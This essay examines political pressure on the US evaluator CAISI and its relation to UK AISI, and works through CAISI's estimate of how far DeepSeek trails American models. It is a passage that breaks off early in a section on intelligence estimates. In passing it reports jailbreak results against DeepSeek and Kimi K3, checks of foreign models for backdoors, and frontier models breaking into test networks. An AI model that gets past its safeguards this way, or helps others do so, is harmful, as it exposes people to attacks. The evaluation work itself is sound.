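Government evaluators don't sell the models they test, but they work for politicians who have their own interests in the results. CAISI is part of an administration that wants American dominance in AI, has had a long dispute with Anthropic, and is divided over how tightly to control powerful models. Officials can influence an evaluator by deciding what it tests, who runs it, what it publishes, whom it reports to, and how much it can spend.

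Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the administration has been able to change CAISI freely because no law sets out the centre's responsibilities. Most of the changes were therefore probably legal, whatever the administration's motives. Journalists learned about several of them from anonymous officials.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute and gives it a new remit | Public announcement |
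| April 2026 | The White House forces out CAISI's director after four days | His departure is public, but the reason comes from press reports and unnamed officials |
| May 2026 | Testing agreements with three companies disappear from the website | The removal is public, but the White House's part in it comes from unnamed sources |
| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
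| July 2026 | CAISI publishes assessments of two Chinese models | CAISI's own publications |
| October 2026 | The government refuses to release its AI testing framework | Official letter |
| November 2026 | Journalists report that CAISI staff informally answer to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### A new name and new questions

Joe Biden's administration founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to develop tests that companies could use before releasing a model. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI policy when he returned to office in January 2025, and in June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the institute's name. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* quotes Lutnick's complaint that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and his statement that "innovators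 will no longer be limited by these standards."

According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. But it would also study how widely people were adopting foreign AI systems, and check them for backdoors (hidden ways to take control) and other covert malicious behaviour. Lutnick also wanted it to assess international competition in AI.

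Earlier in 2025, Wired had reported that the institute's staff had been told to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in models and to test tools that would strengthen America's global position. Capacity Media relays this report without saying who gave the instructions. Ideological bias concerns what a model tends to say, so that instruction had little direct bearing on capability evaluations. The instruction about America's position was directly relevant, because it made the gap between American and foreign models something for government testers to assess.

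In a statement published by NIST, Lutnick later credited Trump's AI Action Plan with CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI then assessed four more Chinese models: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

CAISI has good reasons to study Chinese models: American companies and agencies want to know about models they might download, and CAISI can test models with public weights without anyone's permission. But readers learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones. For example, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. That comparison may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the American models blocked enough.

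The change in CAISI's questions is well documented, and officials announced most of it themselves. It doesn't show that CAISI answered any of the questions dishonestly.

The second renaming, in autumn 2026, put "Super Intelligence" into CAISI's title because that is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last modified on 30 September 2026, also applies the term to all of the agency's AI research and standards work. Evaluators can use the president's term and still report accurate numbers, but readers might wrongly take the new name to mean that the models CAISI tests are superintelligent.

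### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over as director of CAISI in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked at Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*.

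An administration could reasonably worry about putting a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models. But Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety months later. Unless the White House had some other concern about Burns, the dispute with Anthropic explains the different treatment better than a general rule about conflicts of interest.

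Burns was not at CAISI long enough for his removal to change any particular assessment. It may also have affected the people who stayed, who now know that a connection with the wrong company can end a career there. That gives them a reason to hesitate before publishing a result that favours Anthropic, though nobody has shown that any of them has done so.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. The administration has not disclosed his reasons, so his departure is not evidence of pressure, even though it came soon after two disputes involving CAISI. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head as well. Running both leaves a director less time to defend an unpopular finding. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

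### The order to stop publishing

In May 2026, an announcement that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI disappeared from its website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while the officials completed an executive order on AI. The removal hid the agreements from the public, but it does not show that anyone cancelled them. Two people who knew about CAISI's work told Transformer that CAISI was still testing frontier models in the summer.

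Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for government testing, up to 30 days before they plan to give other partners access. The Wall Street Journal reported the following week that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI could continue its testing in private.

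The Journal's sources were again unnamed, and some may have had an interest in the story. They described officials who were upset with Cairncross because they thought he wanted more control over model testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued that security should count for more in evaluations, while the venture capitalist David Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. If CAISI had found a model dangerous, it would therefore have helped one group in the administration and annoyed the other. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston denied any conflict, saying that the whole administration was "working closely together".

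Later events support the claim that publication was restricted, but they also complicate it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. But in August members of Congress asked why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports, and in November the Associated Press still described it as having stopped.

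The order may have covered only American models, the White House may have approved the two July reports as exceptions, or officials may have enforced the ban more strictly after July. If officials exempted only Chinese models, CAISI would tell the public about the dangers of foreign competitors' products but not about similar dangers in American ones. The overall picture would then be misleading even if each report were accurate.

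Governments have legitimate reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers choose a model or a target, and some national-security tests rely on classified information. But UK AISI has published results on the hacking abilities of American models, including Claude Mythos Preview, without publishing instructions for an attack. Security concerns can justify removing details from a report more easily than withholding the whole report.

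### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

As CAISI lost its public role, the government made its most forceful decisions yet about particular models. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, Lutnick then lifted them and said Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, which later approved a wider release.

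CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the ban. Fall also received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle between people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

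Ignoring an evaluation is different from distorting it. CAISI's staff could have tested the models well, reported honestly and still made no difference, because nobody in the government has to follow their advice. Rovner calls this neglect. It leaves the evaluators' conclusion intact, but the public may assume that a decision about a dangerous technology was based on a technical assessment when it was mostly based on other things.

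CAISI has not published its findings, though, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials who imposed the ban overruled a finding that the models were safe or agreed, perhaps for their own reasons, with a finding that they were dangerous. Transformer infers that CAISI had little influence mainly from who took part in the discussions, and its article argues for a stronger CAISI.

Fall may also have played a larger part in ending the ban than in starting it. Politico reported that he was behind the talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. Here too, without the missing evaluation, nobody outside the government and the company can check Lutnick's technical claim that Anthropic had fixed the problem.

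Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking how it decides to limit access. MeriTalk reports that they argued a "black-box" process could drive customers towards Chinese models, since companies cannot rely on a product that the government might suddenly withdraw. They proposed a law setting out a public and predictable process. The senators are political opponents of the president, but their argument should also appeal to officials who want American AI companies to win.

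### The testing framework

Trump's June order required officials to write a framework for testing advanced models. They reportedly met the deadline at the start of August, but have not published the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over the use of government power, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued in September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, describes the suit.

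On 30 October the government replied that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. Officials had found 30 records, with 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of them:

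| Records | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, and privileged internal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model | 46 pages | National security, the same 2015 law, and commercial confidentiality |

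The case for secrecy is stronger for the names of trusted partners than for the whole seven-page framework, although the framework could contain thresholds or methods that would help a developer or foreign government evade the tests. The names come from confidential customer lists, and publishing them would tell attackers which organisations have early access to a powerful model. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson said the government would not necessarily share unclassified information with the public. No court ruling on the government's grounds for secrecy had been reported by early November.

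Protect Democracy is concerned that officials could use secret rules to favour some companies over others. The refusal does not prove that they have, but it prevents outsiders from learning which capabilities the government looks for, what result would delay a release, or what part CAISI plays. A company may also find it hard to treat the tests as voluntary after seeing the Commerce Department restrict Anthropic's models.

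The secret framework may still constrain officials somewhat, because it is dated and a judge or inspector with access to it could later check whether officials followed the same rules for each company. That protection would disappear if officials could revise the framework whenever they disliked a result.

### Whom CAISI answers to

The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an unnamed White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions about AI.

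A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross had probably helped run CAISI since about April. His reported order to stop publishing would then look more like an instruction from a manager than interference from another office, and staff would have felt at least as much pressure to obey it.

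The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published on 8 November, describes a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The Information relied on a serving White House official, so the two reports support each other on the general direction but not the details.

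The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said instead that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, and that he would keep the United States in the lead. Trump has chosen Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to run the force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the appointment is part of an effort to treat model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

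An informal reporting line makes investigation difficult, because a change that a White House official requests by phone may leave no written record. A formal transfer would at least make clear who had the authority to instruct CAISI.

Some people welcome the closer relationship because it might bring CAISI more prominence and money. The decisions about Mythos and Fable are a good argument for their view, since CAISI had technical knowledge at the time but seems to have had no part in making them. But governments also have more reason to control an evaluator's conclusions when those conclusions have influence. Officials had little reason to pressure CAISI over the Anthropic ban if they were going to ignore it anyway, but they would have much more if its report could decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic could launch a product.

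### A small budget

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer estimates CAISI's funding this year at $15 million, because it also counts half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. It says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press comparison implies a British budget of about $80 million, and Transformer's implies just under $90 million.

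CAISI's small budget limits what it can find out. Running a model on AISI's Zero Energy network was cheap, but the network took months to build. An evaluator without the staff to build one has to rely on easier tests, which the best models may all pass, or on information from developers.

CAISI was short of money before the disputes of 2026, and Congress sets most of its funding, so its small budget should not be read as a punishment for unwelcome findings. One bill would have authorised $100 million, but it stalled over an unrelated provision on state AI laws. Another would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House budget rule allows for now.

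OpenAI has become one of CAISI's most prominent supporters. In June it called for the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power. OpenAI may sincerely value good testing, but companies may also prefer civilian evaluators they know to security officials who might delay a launch. Either way, CAISI now has a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it tests. No report suggests this has affected a result.

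### Has anyone altered a finding?

There is no public evidence that officials have changed a CAISI finding. Critics told the Associated Press they worried about officials altering or muting results to please the technology industry, but the article gives no example. Nor has anyone published a CAISI draft that differs from the final version. Historians know from such a draft that Helms deleted a judgement about Soviet intentions in 1969.

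The July assessments provide some evidence that CAISI's findings were sound. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. UK AISI put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. If officials had pressed CAISI to exaggerate America's lead, its estimate of the hacking gap would probably have been longer than UK AISI's, but it was at the short end of UK AISI's range.

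However, not everyone in the administration wanted a long gap, and a finding that contradicted Lutnick's boasts about American dominance could still be useful to other officials. Some were considering restrictions on Chinese models, and a small American lead would strengthen their case. Sacks opposed restrictions, but he too used China's progress to argue against excessive regulation in America.

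The Kimi K3 assessment is better evidence because CAISI and UK AISI carried it out together, so American officials could hardly have changed the result without the British noticing. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the two agencies found that the model was far behind the best American ones at offensive hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks. However, this protection against interference applies only to one report on one Chinese model.

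For American models, the lack of evidence of tampering means much less. Outsiders would normally look for tampering by comparing CAISI's published figures with those of other evaluators, which they can't do if CAISI publishes none. So they would be almost as likely to see no evidence of tampering if it had happened as if it had not. The reports of interference with publication are therefore also a reason to be less confident that the unpublished findings are intact.

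### The United Kingdom's AISI

UK AISI is in some ways closer to political power than CAISI. It belongs to a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. According to Transformer, these links help AISI influence other parts of government, although it has no power to regulate companies. Transformer also notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This may understate CAISI's work, since a system card includes only what the developer chooses to publish.

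| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | NIST, within the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Annual funding | $10–15 million | About $80–90 million |
| Power to regulate | None | None |
| Published model assessments in 2026 | Chinese models | American and Chinese models |
| Word that replaced "Safety" in its name | "Standards", then also "Super Intelligence" | "Security" |

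British politicians also renamed their institute and changed what it would study. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that it would concentrate on security threats, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. As with Lutnick's announcement four months later, politicians were setting the institute's agenda, and the change narrowed what the public could expect to learn. It did not directly reduce the testing of dangerous capabilities, which remained central to AISI's work.

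The British example suggests that an evaluator can work closely with political leaders and still publish. AISI has continued to report on the strongest American models, and in July 2026 it published an estimate of how quickly Chinese models were catching up. Its reports also include facts that weaken their headline findings, such as the faulty router in Zero Energy. But nobody outside AISI knows what it has decided not to publish, so outsiders can't rule out selective publication.

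AISI's position creates other pressures. Its parent department is supposed to attract AI investment as well as deal with AI's risks, and on the day Kyle announced the new name, the government also signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Ministers who want a company's investment or technology may prefer not to embarrass it. But AISI also works with security agencies and competes for public money, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously. Its warnings about hacking serve that interest, although Mythos Preview and the Astra models did break into its test networks.

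AISI also depends on foreign companies for early access to models and for versions without safeguards. A company that disliked AISI's conclusions could offer less access next time, and AISI has no legal power to demand it. The American government can restrict access too. Its June order against Anthropic, read literally, applied to all foreign nationals, including British government testers, though officials may have exempted them.

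## A worked case: US estimates of how far DeepSeek trails

Outsiders can check CAISI's reports on DeepSeek against other people's tests of the same models, which they can't do with its unpublished work on American models. CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek twice. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, and in May 2026 it estimated the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek and several independent groups estimated shorter lags, which raises the question of whether politics explains the difference.

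### What Lutnick said and what CAISI measured

CAISI's 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI says the AI Action Plan that prompted the study directs it to "conduct research and publish evaluations" of leading Chinese models and to assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems. Only the instruction about Chinese models mentions publication.

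Lutnick summarised the results in the press release: "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The scores support him on hacking but much less on other skills. CAISI published these percentages of tasks solved in December 2025, in a later report on a different Chinese model:

| Benchmark | Skill | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
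| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

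GPT-5 solved 84 per cent more Cybench tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model at the time, but the two were almost level on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Opus 4, one of the American models CAISI had chosen for comparison, on science and both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the group that anyone could download, on everything except hacking.

Lutnick added that DeepSeek's weakness "isn't just technical", and CAISI did find serious security problems. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. That result matters to a company choosing a model, but it doesn't measure how far DeepSeek trails in capability.

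Lutnick therefore claimed more than the capability results supported. That shows how a politician presented the report, but not that anyone changed a score in it. CAISI's press release did not give the lag in months. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in autumn 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by three months on average.

### How scores became "about eight months"

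CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. The main results, again as percentages of tasks solved, were:

| Benchmark | Who built it | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | CAISI, from Arizona State University challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | CAISI, not public | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | ARC Prize, semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
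| SWE-bench Verified (software) | OpenAI | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | OpenAI | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Academic researchers | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | CAISI, from a mock contest | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | CAISI, from a student contest | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | CAISI, from a student contest | 99 | 94 | 96 |
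| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the combined score with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. AI models take the place of students, and benchmark tasks take the place of questions. The probability p that a model completes a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The method can compare models even if they have not all taken the same tests.

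A model with ability θ has odds of success p/(1 − p) = e^(θ − δ) on a task of difficulty δ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI scaled its scores so that 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4's. *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 (2026)*, a July report, uses a scale of 400 points for a tenfold change in odds, which makes the ratio about 14. The two ratios differ because the threefold figure is a rounded version of the same rule.

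Odds of 12.5 to 1 do not mean that GPT-5.5 is 12.5 times as capable. If V4 completes a task half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93 per cent chance of completing it. If V4 completes a task 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is 99 per cent, a difference that many users would hardly notice.

CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, but hard tests still influence the score more than easy ones. In this statistical model, the information a task provides about an AI's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the AI's chance of completing the task, so it is highest when that chance is even. A task that V4 completes half the time provides over six times as much information as one it completes 96 per cent of the time. The mathematics tests are now so easy for the best AIs that the results barely distinguish between them.

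CAISI converted scores into months by plotting each country's best models by release date and fitting a trend line to each group. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

Converting a gap in scores into months depends on how quickly American models improve. If GPT-5 scored about 800, then the best American score rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's margin of error for V4, plus or minus 28 points, would therefore equal only about two weeks either way. But that margin doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, which matters far more. On six of the nine tests, V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, and on four it beat Opus 4.6. Almost all of the eight-month lag comes from the other three tests, where V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more.

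### Why other estimates are lower

CAISI contrasted its estimate with the results DeepSeek had chosen to publish, on which V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then roughly two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months". In the passage, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, DeepSeek wrote that V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two models were four to five months old and the others about two, so DeepSeek's estimate was, if anything, modest for those results. By mentioning only the two-month comparison, CAISI made DeepSeek look more boastful than it was.

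In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That estimate compares open and closed models from any country and averages over several months and developers, whereas CAISI matched one model with GPT-5.

Epoch's figures also show that a gap in ability corresponds only loosely to a gap in time. Epoch put the average gap at eight points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so someone who used only that pair to convert points into months would report twice the lag. Estimates for single models are even less certain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from April, includes its central estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of that uncertainty may be common to all the models and so not affect their order.

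In July the British institute AISI tested V4 on hacking alone. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, but both figures come from another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. On narrow hacking tasks, V4 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. V4's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months. AISI has fewer network tests than narrow tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence.

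The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* offers the best explanation for why these estimates differ. It measures, on 17 benchmarks, how long open models took to reach each score after a closed model first reached it. The lag is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
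|---|---|---|
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | V4 with American models | About 2 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 with the best models, on standard reasoning tests | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open with best closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | Open with closed models | 4 to 6 |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | V4 with closed models | 5 |
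| AISI, The Last Ones | V4 with closed models | More than 7 |
| CAISI | V4 with American models, five domains | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | Open with closed models | 8 to 10 |

Two problems with the essay's private tests would exaggerate the lag. Testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. Some developers of closed models also had access to supposedly private questions. But developers probably train on tasks that resemble the private tests, so the essay speculates that the lag in real work is larger than these tests show.

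All of these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open models have caught up with. They don't predict how long open models will take to match today's best closed models, which could be more than eight months if American progress has sped up.

The sources also disagree on whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025. AISI found that the lag on hacking, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed. But AISI warned that open models might not soon match the big advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

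### Was CAISI's estimate biased?

V4 did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, so some critics of CAISI are wrong to object that the model did badly only on the centre's own tests. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, but it also built the three mathematics tests, on which V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 and beat Opus 4.6. Only PortBench is fully closed to outsiders, and CAISI has promised to publish a detailed description of it.

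Brand and Lambert (2026), who write about open models for the newsletter Interconnects, make a better criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They point out that V4's low combined score comes from the three tests with the largest gaps, and that each of these tests has a weakness. CAISI ran V4 on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest with its statistical model. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard.

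The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 is the least serious of these problems. According to a commenter on the LessWrong essay, CAISI's method also scored Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 about six points below their official results, so it did not single out DeepSeek. The incomplete hacking test is more worrying, but AISI also found V4 well behind the best closed models, using different tasks. As for PortBench, the essay's private tests show a similar lag, and CAISI ran none of them.

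Brand and Lambert also object to the software CAISI used to run the models. CAISI gave each one a simple set of tools and a fixed token budget, although developers train their models to work in more elaborate programs such as Claude Code. A better setup would probably raise every model's score, but nobody knows whether it would raise DeepSeek's more than the others'. Brand thinks open models are closer to the best closed ones than Lambert does.

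Equal token budgets may also disadvantage DeepSeek, because its tokens are cheap. AISI calculated that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4, so an attacker with $85 could run V4 about 70 times. More attempts can't help if V4 never finds a way past some step, but they might make up for much of the difference on short hacking tasks, where an attacker can tell at once whether an attempt worked.

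#### The cost comparison

CAISI's cost comparison excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The second criterion removed the expensive models that would have made V4 look cheapest. AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, its nearest match on narrow hacking tasks, and found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 $0.28.

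The filter makes sense if the question is whether a customer can buy similar quality more cheaply from an American company. Even against the American model that remained after filtering, CAISI found that V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. In 2025 CAISI had found the reverse, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), with GPT-5 mini costing 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results. If CAISI had wanted to please Lutnick, it would have had little reason to publish the new finding.

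#### How much its precautions prove

CAISI said that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. If so, it could not have kept only the tests that V4 failed. But it gave no dated list that an outsider could check. The three tests that counted most against V4 were new since the 2025 report, and CAISI could have known how earlier Chinese models performed on them. There is no evidence that it chose them for that reason, and it had a good reason to replace older tests that the best models had nearly mastered.

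CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set V4 up correctly. The matching score is good evidence that it had. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the match can't show that CAISI's tools let V4 perform at its best on long programming or hacking tasks.

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 is a useful check on the method. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 on eight of the same tests. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on the hacking challenges, against 32 for V4, and the two models were within about two points of each other on the other seven tests. Yet CAISI matched V4 with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December. The July assessment left out ARC-AGI-2 and added a new hacking test, so some of this apparent four-month advance may come from the change of tests.

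Different tests can also give very different lags for the same model. CAISI's match put GLM-5.2 six months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis, matched the model with GPT-5.4, and got 3.4 months. Defensible benchmarks can produce a difference that large, so CAISI could find a longer lag than others without distorting anything.

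The administration chose the question, but nobody has shown that the administration changed either of CAISI's conclusions about DeepSeek. The eight-month estimate is at the high end but close to the results of private tests by others. CAISI also published the scores that critics need to challenge the estimate.

### What happened to the estimate

People in the policy debate cited the eight-month figure without mentioning the three tests behind it. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* described DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months as broadly consistent with estimates of a roughly seven-month American lead. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) repeated the eight-month figure and argued that the lead was gone. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just placed above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation company Arena's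 ranking of models at designing the visible parts of websites.

A week later, NIST published the joint American and British tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability. On 41 real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. A model can lead at web design and still trail badly at hacking, so neither result measures "America's lead" overall.

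The estimate for DeepSeek is also out of date. CAISI tested the preview of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released in April. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, an August version scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, eight points above the preview and roughly ten below the best closed models.

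## What intelligence research has learned about correcting estimates

As people repeated CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek trailed by about eight months, they dropped its caveats. Intelligence agencies have had similar trouble since the early Cold War. They have tried to improve their estimates by standardising the wording, comparing forecasts with what happened, and assigning someone to argue the other side. Researchers have good evidence that readers understand numbers better than words, and that agencies can score many of their forecasts. They have much less evidence that formal methods of challenging a conclusion make it more accurate.

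### What "likely" means

In 1951 a US national estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A policymaker wasn't sure what the phrase meant, so Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had helped to write and approve the sentence what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 1 to 4 (a 20 per cent chance) to 4 to 1 (an 80 per cent chance), according to Mandel and Tetlock (2018) in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*.

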